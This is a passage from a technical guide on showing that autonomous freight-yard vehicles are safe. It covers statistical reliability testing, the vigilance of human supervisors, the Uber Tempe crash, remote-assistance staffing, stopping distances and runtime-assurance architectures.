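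Littlewood and Strigini give a rule for someone with no prior knowledge of a system: after a time t without failure, the chance of surviving another t is 50%. By this rule, after 3,000 hours without a hazardous failure, the yard's driving software has an even chance of one in the next 3,000, which the fleet would complete in about three weeks of normal work. This is no reason to reject the software, because the claim allows three such failures on average in that time, but it shows how much the yard depends on its safeguards. In another of their examples, an assessor who wants an even chance that a system will last a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand, essentially has to begin the test already believing that it will last that long.

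Testing is still worthwhile for the yard. Butler and Finelli classify rates between one failure per 1,000 hours and one per 10 million hours as moderate, and the yard's target falls in that range. The direct test is too slow to be practical, but it would take years rather than millennia.

Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Showing that driverless cars do at least as well would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The miles needed depend heavily on what testers count. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one could support a claim about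 injuries. For the same reason, the yard's owner counts hazardous failures, which are more frequent than injuries.

Regulators ask for much less driving than this. California's rules, announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026), require manufacturers of light vehicles to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 without one before they apply to deploy. A phase completed without a failure supports a failure rate below about one in 16,700 miles. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers have one reported crash per 526,000 miles, so the test cannot rule out a vehicle that crashes 30 times as often. A vehicle that crashed five times as often as human drivers would have a 62% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. Heavy vehicles must drive 500,000 miles in each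 phase, which supports a rate below one in 167,000 if there are no failures. The required mileage can expose a very unsafe vehicle, but evidence that a vehicle is as safe as a human driver has to come from the safety case that California also requires.

### Adding what is already known

A vehicle's developer has evidence about it besides test mileage. Engineers may have checked the protective stop's code line by line, and earlier models may have good records. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with test results. An assessor starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates these probabilities as results arrive.

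But nobody can honestly give a probability for every possible failure rate, and if no failures occur, the answer depends heavily on the probabilities the assessor made up. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring less information. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) require two statements: how confident the assessor is that the system meets a strict engineering goal, and the lowest failure rate that is physically plausible. Many priors fit these statements, and the method uses whichever gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

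Suppose the yard's assessor is 90% sure that events happen at most once in 10 million vehicle-hours, a hundred times better than the target. For a failure-free test, the worst prior places that 90% exactly at the goal. It places the other 10% just above the target, because a fleet that only just misses the target is the hardest bad fleet to detect. The confidence after a clean test is then:

0.9 × P(clean at goal) ÷ [0.9 × P(clean at goal) + 0.1 × P(clean at target)]

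This reaches 95% after about 75,000 vehicle-hours, a quarter of the direct test. If the assessor starts only 10% sure, it takes about 520,000 hours, much longer than the direct test. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for road deaths. Kalra and Paddock's analysis required 275 million miles to support a claim about the death rate. Zhao and colleagues needed 69 million miles to support the same claim with 90% prior confidence, and 476 million with 10%.

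The method is sound, but in the favourable case the 75,000 hours raise confidence only from 90% to 95%. Most of that confidence comes from the initial 90%, which is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, together with the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence such a record can justify. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor started with no opinion of it, the expected chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes out of eight. For the yard, each success would be an earlier fleet that had been shown to achieve a rate of one event in 10 million hours, and no such fleet is likely to exist.

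Even a small doubt about a safety argument can also greatly raise the estimated risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an argument that the chance of a mishap is one in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, and the true figure would then be one in 100, the average is about one in 1,000, almost all of it due to the possibility that the argument is wrong.

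Failures and updates can add many miles to the testing required under this method. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a single death raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a standard prior that treats all rates as equally likely. In another, a car has completed its 69 million miles when the developer releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, no more testing is needed. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million more miles, and if 80% sure, 170 million.

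A developer can also extend a system's use step by step. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes this approach, with each period of safe operation supporting the next and the risk at each step kept acceptable. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), Bishop and colleagues consider some such practice inevitable, because any safety claim made before deployment has a real chance of being wrong. In the yard, this could mean running one vehicle in a fenced-off row before running ten among people. The early steps expose fewer people, but operating hours accumulate slowly.

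### Stopping early and trying again

The bounds so far hold only if testers fix the length of the test in advance and run it once, which is inconvenient when trials are expensive. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% success rate from 70% takes about 356 trials per robot policy (the rule, often learned, by which a robot chooses its actions). Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that laboratories typically run 10 to 60 trials per setting. The stated confidence becomes false if testers give in to the temptation to add a few trials after disappointing results and stop once the results look good.

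Sequential tests let testers check the results after every trial. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) describes one for comparing two policies. It keeps a running score that starts at 1. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the score is not expected to rise, and it has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. Testers can stop as soon as it reaches 20 and conclude with 95% confidence that the new policy is better. On data that included over 4,500 trials with real robots, the method cut the amount of testing by up to 70% compared with fixed-length tests.

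The yard can use the same idea to test whether the protective stop works at least 90% of the time. The testers start a score at 1 and multiply it by 1.1 after each success and by 0.1 after each failure. For a stop that works exactly 90% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the bet is fair. The score passes 20 after 32 successes in a row, or after 57 trials if one of them fails. The fixed tests take 29 and 46 trials, but the testers have to choose between them beforehand. With the running score, they can continue after a failure.

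Repeating a fixed test until the system passes is worse than stopping early. A stop that works exactly 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the 29-trial test, but a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Restarting the count of hours after each failure has the same effect. Driving software with a hazardous failure rate of one per 1,000 hours will eventually run for 3,000 hours without a failure, after about 19,000 hours in total on average. If the developer submits only that run, the assessor will not know about the 19 or so failures before it. Buyers should ask for the full log of attempts.

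Retesting is legitimate after a real repair, but each attempt should use up part of the permitted error. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) keeps an overall guarantee across repeated tests in this way. For the yard, the permitted chance of a false pass could be 2.5% on the first attempt and halve on each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The protective stop would then need 36 consecutive successes on the first attempt, 42 on the second and 49 on the third.

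### Keeping conditions apart

Suppose testers run 29 trials of the protective stop, 26 in daylight and three at dusk, and all succeed. Together, the trials support 90% reliability for that mix of conditions, but the three dusk trials alone support only 37% reliability at dusk. If a third of the yard's hazardous failures happen at dusk, the combined figure could be badly wrong.

Pooling test results is common in robotics. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on robot policies, combines results across tasks and acknowledges that this treats the tasks as interchangeable. That may be acceptable when comparing research methods, but good results in daylight don't show that a robot is safe around a worker coupling trailers at dusk.

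*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests each condition separately. Its method is for buyers who receive a learned policy as a sealed program they cannot inspect. Testers add errors to the robot's sensor readings and movements, run many simulated episodes at each level of error, and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate at that level. The levels at which the bound is low enough make up the policy's operational design domain. If there are no failures, the bound comes from the same formula as before, and 45 episodes support a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. An episode also counts as a failure if the robot does not complete its task, so giving up early does not make a policy look safe.

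The method depends on independent trials, which GS and colleagues get by resetting the simulator each time. Testers in a real yard cannot reset the weather, and *Physical AI* warns that trials may not be independent if they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. Thirty stops by one vehicle on one afternoon, with the same dummy in the same place, are closer to one trial than thirty. Methods such as the one in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) can supplement a few real trials with many simulated ones.

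Testing each combination of conditions separately quickly increases the number of trials. Three kinds of light, two kinds of ground and three worker postures make 18 combinations, which need 522 trials at 29 each. If the stop were exactly 90% reliable in all 18, about one combination would still pass by luck. The owner can reduce the number of trials by grouping conditions when engineers have good reason to expect no difference between them, such as dry and slightly damp ground for a laser scanner. Dusk and crouching workers should each have their own 29 trials, because the sensors and the supervisor are most likely to fail together in those conditions.

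## Testing whether the supervisor can do the job

To meet its target, the freight yard needs a supervisor who catches 90% of the hazardous failures that get past the protective stop. To show that a supervisor can do this, testers have to stage failures and count how many the supervisor stops in time. A training certificate is not enough evidence, just as an assessor would not accept a protective stop based on its specification alone.

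### What to measure

A stop counts only if it comes before a deadline, which depends on the vehicle's speed and stopping distance. Average response times can hide missed deadlines. If a supervisor presses stop after one second on nine occasions and after 21 seconds on the tenth, the average is only three seconds. But at the yard's top speed, the tenth vehicle will have travelled about 100 metres by the time the supervisor presses stop.

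Testers also need to count false stops. A supervisor who halts a vehicle whenever a worker comes into view will catch every failure but move very few trailers. By the yard's figures, the supervisor faces a real failure about once in 125 shifts, so one mistaken stop per shift means about 125 mistaken stops for every real failure. A supervisor with that record may well start to hesitate before stopping a vehicle.

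A fall in the number of failures caught can have several causes, and counting false stops helps to tell them apart. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of research on monitoring, much of which uses signal detection theory. The theory separates an observer's ability to tell a signal from normal activity, known as sensitivity or d′, from the observer's readiness to report one. For the yard:

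d′ = z(share of failures stopped) − z(share of harmless episodes stopped)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a supervisor starts a shift by stopping 90% of failures and 10% of harmless close passes, so d′ is about 2.6. An hour later, the supervisor is stopping 75% of failures and 3% of harmless passes, and d′ is still about 2.6. The supervisor can tell danger from normal traffic as well as before but has become more reluctant to press the button, so promising not to blame anyone for a false stop might help. If the supervisor had still been stopping 10% of harmless passes, d′ would have dropped to about 2.0, and a clearer picture or a break would be a better remedy.

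The supervisor may also have stopped looking, which reduces both correct and false stops. Klein and Feltmate warn that the resulting figures are hard to distinguish from those produced by a mixture of reluctance to stop and lower sensitivity. Testers should therefore record where the supervisor looks as well as when the supervisor presses stop.

### Why attention fades

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines vigilance as the ability to monitor one's surroundings and detect rare but critical events. During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they were on watch, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

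Mackworth built a clock with a pointer that moved one step a second around a plain white face. Twelve times in 20 minutes, it skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Participants missed many more skips after the first 30 minutes and did not recover while they kept watching, but those who took the break recovered fully.

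*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, reports that accuracy drops by about 10% after half an hour. A supervisor who started at 95% would fall to about 85%, below what the yard needs. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15. A ten-minute demonstration at the control desk would therefore miss most of the decline.

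Instructions did little to help. Mackworth gave one group a second display showing an aircraft and told them to expect more signals when it entered a danger zone, but they performed no better. Another group received a telephone call after an hour urging them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Klein and Feltmate attribute the benefit to the interruption, because urging people to pay attention had no effect by itself. In a later experiment they describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in performance. The yard's owner would therefore gain more from scheduling breaks than from putting up posters about staying alert.

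The clock skipped 36 times an hour, whereas a failure reaches the yard's supervisor about once in 1,000 hours. People detect rare signals less reliably, which makes the yard's task harder. But a vehicle heading for a worker is easier to detect than a skipped step, because it is larger and stays on the screen longer. Laboratory results therefore cannot establish the yard's figure, although they give good reason to doubt that it will be 90%.

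*Complacency* is poor monitoring that develops because a machine rarely fails, and it gets worse as the machine improves. It is distinct from tiredness on a long watch. A supervisor may show no sign of complacency in the first week but a great deal after six months without an incident, so new recruits are the wrong people to test.

Even an alert supervisor can misread the scene. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper about supervising drones, describes three levels of situational awareness: perceiving what matters, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. The yard's supervisor might see a vehicle in one row and a worker in the next without realising that they are approaching the same corner. Separate camera feeds, status panels and maps make this more likely, because the supervisor has to combine them mentally.

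Testers can measure the supervisor's awareness by blanking the screens at a random moment and asking which vehicles are moving, who is near them and where each vehicle will be in ten seconds. They should do this on different shifts from the staged failures, because the interruption would restore the supervisor's vigilance.

Better displays may help the supervisor. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), people monitored autonomous ground and aerial vehicles in hazardous conditions. In questionnaires, they reported better overall awareness with touch cues, with or without visual ones, than with visual cues alone, and no increase in workload. But a supervisor who feels more aware may not stop more vehicles. In service, cues can warn only of hazards that a sensor has detected, and the yard relies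 on its supervisor to catch the ones that sensors miss.

### The operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

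The system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then withheld braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to, in case the hazard was a false alarm or the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning until 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

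That left the operator, who spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. A television programme was streaming to her account throughout the trip. She looked down again six seconds before impact, looked up with about one second left, and started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

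Nothing in her employment record suggested any of this. She had completed at least three weeks of training, in a programme that included dummies crossing the road on a closed course. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, had never received a reprimand, and had won an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. An assessor who judged Uber's human safeguard by the company's hiring standards and training would have approved it.

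Better evidence was available from a camera in the car that pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber did use such recordings to identify 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber therefore knew that some operators were looking at their phones, yet about five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator also had to record unusual events on a tablet, which meant looking away from the road.

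The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that it makes little sense to put the main blame on the driver if dozens of uneventful laps inevitably erode a driver's vigilance. He is right about the design, because a safeguard is poor if it depends on people doing what they reliably fail to do. But streaming a programme for a whole trip goes beyond fading attention, and regular checks of the recordings could have caught it. For a buyer, how often operators looked away matters more than who was to blame, and Uber could have measured it before the fatal crash.

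Uber went back to two operators, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and fitted a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. The yard could monitor its control desk the same way at little cost. However, someone can look at the right screen without thinking about it, so gaze records should supplement the staged failures, not replace them.

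### How many vehicles one person can oversee

Olsen and Wood's fan-out equation divides a robot's activity time by its interaction time. A common variant uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without any attention:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The added 1 counts the robot the supervisor is dealing with while the others run. Both versions give the same result if activity time covers the whole cycle, including the interaction.

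Suppose trials show that each vehicle in the yard runs for 30 minutes between interventions, and that each intervention takes three minutes. Fan-out is then 30 ÷ 3 + 1 = 11. Each vehicle needs the supervisor for three minutes in every 33, so ten vehicles would keep the supervisor busy for 30 minutes in every 33, or 91% of the time, if requests were evenly spaced. If the times instead vary randomly around the same averages (following an exponential distribution), requests queue, and a vehicle waits about five minutes on average for the supervisor. On average, about two of the ten vehicles are standing still. With five vehicles, the average wait would be less than a minute and a half.

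The effect on safety is worse than the effect on productivity. Vehicles waiting in a queue make no new requests, so the supervisor is busy about 79% of the time rather than 91%. That leaves only about a fifth of the shift for watching the whole yard. A failure that raises no alarm will usually happen while the supervisor is busy with another vehicle, and a supervisor who misses most of the failures that happen then cannot catch 90% overall. For the supervisor to be free 90% of the time, each vehicle would have to run for about five hours between interventions. If the trials confirm that vehicles run for 30 minutes between interventions and that each intervention takes three minutes, the claim that one person can supervise ten vehicles fails. The owner would then need a second person to handle requests, or vehicles that need much less help.

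*Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control at road works, tests how one operator copes with parallel requests from several automated vehicles. It cites a question from Hashimoto and colleagues about how many additional operators the other vehicles in a group need when one needs a takeover. They may need none if they can ask for help and wait safely, but somebody has to keep watching vehicles that can fail without asking.

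An older study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) suggests that the number of vehicles also affects how well supervisors sustain attention. It divided 48 men into three groups, who monitored a simulated air traffic display with 4, 8 or 16 targets for two hours. Ten critical signals appeared every half-hour. The groups with 4 and 8 targets showed no decline, but the group with 16 responded more slowly from the start and slowed further, mainly because very long delays became more common. The yard has ten vehicles, which is between 8 and 16. Its failures are also far rarer than the study's signals, so the results for 4 and 8 targets are not very reassuring.

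### What remote staff do for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless vehicles on public roads already have one person serve many vehicles. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how they do it. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, replied that its remote staff give advice only when a lorry requests it, and that if nobody answers, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway.

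Waymo's reply reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. But Waymo states that these agents do not monitor the cars for trouble. A car sends a question, an agent typically answers within seconds, and the agent then returns to a pool to wait for the next request. The ratio therefore measures how many cars one person can answer when the cars avoid collisions by themselves. A developer who cites it to the yard's owner has not shown that one person can watch 43 vehicles, or even ten.

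Outsiders cannot calculate Waymo's fan-out either, because all seven companies declined to disclose how often their staff help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the public needs this figure to judge how autonomous the vehicles really are. Waymo regards it as a trade secret and says its cars resolve most requests for help themselves before an agent answers, which is a fair reason not to treat every request as a failure. A buyer should still see the figure before signing a contract, because staffing depends on it.

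Staffing that suits an ordinary day can also fail when many vehicles need help at once for the same reason. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm. So many asked at once that requests backed up, and some cars held up traffic while they waited. In the yard, a floodlight failure could stop all ten vehicles together. At three minutes each, the last would wait 27 minutes. That would only be an inconvenience if every vehicle had stopped somewhere safe, but it could be dangerous if one were blocking an ambulance's route. Testers should include a shift in which all ten vehicles stop at once. Zoox, another of the seven companies, monitors how busy its staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary, and the yard could do the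 same with its vehicles.

The delay on the connection is the easiest part of the supervisor's response to measure. The companies gave Markey's office these figures for one-way delay:

| Company | One-way delay | Distance covered at the yard's top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 milliseconds (median) | 0.75 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 milliseconds (median) | 1.25 m |
| May Mobility | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | 0.5–0.7 m, 2.5 m at worst |
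| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | 1 m |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back | 1.5 m and 0.4 m |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst | 1.7 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. According to Markey's office, research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. When a yard supervisor stops a robot, the connection delays both the picture and the command. Even so, a supervisor who takes two seconds to react adds 10 metres to the stopping distance, far more than a typical connection does. The owner should set a limit on the delay but expect to gain more from helping the supervisor notice danger sooner.

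The companies' staffing rules differ widely. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility's agents work shifts of seven and three-quarter hours, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. Waymo tests its agents on each type of request before they may answer it and retrains them every six months. About half of its agents are in the Philippines, and Markey's office criticises Waymo for accepting their Philippine driving licences. These rules are sensible ways to select and rest people, but the companies' replies contain no measured error rates. Someone who only answers questions may cope well with 75 minutes at a stretch, but someone who has to watch for silent failures will have lost much of their vigilance long before the break.

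Supervisors can also make mistakes when answering a robot's questions. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The investigation is still open.

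The car had stopped correctly, and the agent made things worse. All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice, and his office says the incident casts doubt on this. His office also questions whether the agent had a US driving licence, but a licence would not obviously have helped the agent answer a question about what was on the screen. For the yard, testers should also stage similar cases, in which a vehicle has stopped for a good reason, and count how often the supervisor releases it too soon.

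### Designing the trial

The people in the trial should be the ones who will do the job. The developer's engineers know how the vehicles tend to fail, and volunteers at the desk for a day have had no time to become complacent. The owner should choose participants at random from experienced supervisors on the normal roster, including those who work nights.

Supervisors should work full shifts with the usual breaks and the usual load of requests. They should agree in advance to staged failures, which should come at times they can't predict, including the last hour of the shift. The failures should resemble those that the protective stop misses, such as a vehicle that keeps moving towards a worker crouching at dusk.

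Failures can be staged without putting anyone in danger. At first, the supervisor can sit at a duplicate desk that shows the live yard, while a colleague at the real desk stays in charge. At a random moment, software replaces one vehicle's camera pictures with pictures of a prepared failure and records whether and when the supervisor presses stop. People may be less careful at a desk where their mistakes have no consequences, or more careful because they know testers are watching them. A smaller number of trials at the real desk, with the colleague supervising the real vehicle, would show whether the results differ there.

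*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who begin with frequent signals detect more signals later, even when signals become rare. A morning of intensive practice before the trial will therefore inflate the supervisors' results. The practice is legitimate only if the yard will repeat it just as often in service.

The rule of 29 successes in a row can be misleading if testers pool the results of different people. Suppose one of the yard's ten supervisors catches half of the failures and the other nine catch all of them. The average catch rate is 95%, so the group has about a 23% chance of passing, but the event rate is five times the target whenever the weak supervisor is on duty. Testing each supervisor separately takes 290 successful trials instead of 29. A reasonable compromise is to test the group first, then give anyone who misses more than one failure further trials before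 they work alone.

Testers should also ask the supervisors how far they trust the vehicles in clear weather, in rain and at dusk, and compare the answers with how often the vehicles fail in those conditions and how often the supervisors check them. If the vehicles detect people less well in rain, a supervisor who rates them lower in rain but checks them no more often has understood the weakness without acting on it. More teaching about the sensors would be unlikely to help, but the owner could change the display to draw attention to vehicles working in rain.

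### When failures are too rare to wait for

A realistic trial appears impractically slow, since 29 failures would take nearly six years to reach the supervisor in normal service. Staging one per shift reduces this to 29 shifts. But a supervisor who sees a failure every day will be more alert than one who sees two a year, so the faster test overstates how well the supervisor would perform in normal service.

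Testers can measure how much the frequency of failures affects supervisors' performance by varying it. They might stage 29 failures at an average of one per shift and another 29 at an average of one every five shifts. The second set would take 145 shifts, or about six working weeks with five duplicate desks. If supervisors catch 97% of the frequent failures and 80% of the rarer ones, they would probably catch an even smaller share in service, and the owner should not claim 90%. Similar catch rates at the two frequencies would be encouraging, but one failure every five shifts is still 25 times the rate in service.

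The owner can close most of that gap by continuing to stage failures after deployment at the same rate as in the trial. Supervisors would then face failures about as often in service as in the test, and the regular practice should help them stay vigilant. Each staged failure would also add to the evidence. The main danger is that supervisors start to assume every failure is a drill, so the yard would have to treat a slow response to a drill as seriously as one to a real failure.

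Some owners will decide that this testing is too much trouble for a safeguard that may catch only half of what it should. They can rely on a 99% protective stop instead. The supervisor would still be useful for catching failures nobody anticipated, but the yard could meet its target without depending on someone to notice a crouching worker on one of ten screens at the end of a night shift.

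## Testing the stop control, the communication link and the automatic fallback

Even if a supervisor notices a failure promptly, the vehicle may not stop in time if the stop command is slow or gets lost, or if the brakes respond badly. If the link fails completely, the vehicle has to reach a safe state without the supervisor's help.

### From the screen to a halted vehicle

The time needed to stop a vehicle has three parts, according to Robohub's *Developing trust in autonomous robots* (2015): the person's reaction time, the signal delays and the mechanical stopping time. The distance the vehicle covers in that time is:

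d = v(t_human + t_link) + v²/2a

Here v is the speed and a is the deceleration under braking. The supervisor's reaction time, t_human, runs from when the danger appears on the screen to when they press stop. The link time, t_link, covers the delays in the video, the command and the brakes.

Suppose the vehicle is moving at the yard's top speed of 5 metres per second and brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the supervisor takes 2 seconds to react and the link and brakes add 0.3 seconds, the vehicle travels 11.5 metres before it starts to slow and another 5 metres while braking, for a total of 16.5 metres. If the supervisor takes 5 seconds, the total is 31.5 metres. The extra 3 seconds add 15 metres, which is three times the braking distance, so better brakes could not make up for the delay.

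Testers can measure each part separately:

- **Picture delay.** Put a flashing lamp in front of the vehicle's camera, then film the lamp and the supervisor's screen together.
- **Reaction time.** Take this from the trials with staged failures, using the slow responses as well as the typical ones.
- **Command delay.** Synchronise the clocks at the desk and on the vehicle, and send thousands of commands from every part of the yard.
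- **Brake delay.** Time the gap between the arrival of the command and the first loss of speed.
- **Braking.** Use the heaviest permitted trailer on wet ground. If the deceleration falls to 1.5 m/s², the braking distance grows from 5 metres to 8.3.

They should then test the whole chain at once, because a delay between two parts is easy to miss when each is tested separately. The slowest commands matter more than the average. The California DMV's *Express Terms*, a January 2026 draft of the state's rules, asks manufacturers for the average and maximum delay between a vehicle and its remote assistant, and for a description of how they tested the vehicles' ability to cope with it.

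### When the supervisor's stop counts

The same formula gives the highest speed at which a vehicle can stop in time. In the last column, the protective stop is assumed to take 0.3 seconds to detect a person and apply the brakes.

| Distance at which the danger appears | Supervisor takes 2 s | Supervisor takes 5 s | Protective stop alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.9 m/s | 0.9 m/s | 4.3 m/s |
| 10 m | 3.4 m/s | 1.8 m/s | 5 m/s (yard limit) |
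| 20 m | 5 m/s (yard limit) | 3.4 m/s | 5 m/s (yard limit) |

If a worker steps out from between two trailers 10 metres ahead, a fast supervisor can prevent a collision only if the vehicle is travelling at 3.4 m/s (about 12 km/h) or less. The owner can lower the speed limit between the parking rows or accept that the supervisor offers no protection against this hazard. Accepting this affects the safety claim, which requires the supervisor to catch 90% of the failures that get past the protective stop. If one in five of those failures involves someone who appears less than 16.5 metres ahead, even an alert supervisor can catch at most 80%.

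### Runtime assurance

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor saw the danger from another aircraft and ordered him three times by radio to recover. The radio worked, but the pilot was unconscious. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

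*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance. A monitor checks the system while it runs and overrides the main controller when a safety limit is near. The main controller can be a person or software that is too complex to verify. In the *simplex architecture*, the monitor switches control to a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. The yard's protective stop works this way, with a backup that only brakes.

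The monitor must act while the backup can still prevent harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. If a worker is standing in a yard vehicle's path, the protective stop must trigger when the vehicle is at least 6.5 metres away. If the worker is walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 m/s, that distance rises to about 10 metres, because the worker keeps walking during the 2.3 seconds the vehicle takes to stop.

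The supervisor is meant to catch the failures that the protective stop misses, but a supervisor who waits to see whether the stop works will always be too late. With a standing worker, the supervisor has to notice the danger at 16.5 metres, 10 metres before the protective stop would act. With a walking worker, the distance is about 23 metres. The driving software should therefore normally start to slow down for people at 25 metres, so that the supervisor can notice early if the vehicle fails to slow.

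The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *latched* systems, which stay under the backup's control until a stated condition holds, from unlatched ones, which return control as soon as the system is safe again. The yard's protective stop should latch, because otherwise a vehicle could creep forward whenever a worker bent down out of the sensor's view.

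A big advantage of runtime assurance is that a developer can change the main controller without verifying the monitor again. But Hobbs and colleagues expect runtime assurance to add to confidence in the main controller, not to replace it. If an update makes the yard's driving software fail ten times as often, a protective stop that catches 90% of failures will miss ten times as many.

### The F3269 standard

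The standards organisation ASTM International publishes F3269, a framework for runtime assurance in aircraft. A freight yard cannot use it to certify vehicles, but its rules are still useful. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the thinking behind the second edition, which they helped to draft. The monitor, the switch and the backup must meet the level of assurance that the main controller would have needed by itself. Data from unverified sources must pass a check before the monitor uses it.

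The most useful rule for the yard is that wherever the main controller operates, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a backup must be able to keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designers must add it or forbid operation there. For example, if a trailer blocks the vehicle's rear sensors while the vehicle reverses into a dock, the protective stop does not cover the area behind the trailer. The owner must then fit sensors to the trailers or the docks, or keep people out while vehicles reverse.

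The published edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) also allows a person to be the backup. Under the coverage rule, the yard's supervisor could do this only where there is enough distance for a person to respond.

Braking is easy to verify as a backup, but some robots need a more complicated one, such as a walking robot that may fall if it just stops moving its legs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks while the system runs, so even a neural network can serve as the backup.

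### Learned software in a fighter jet

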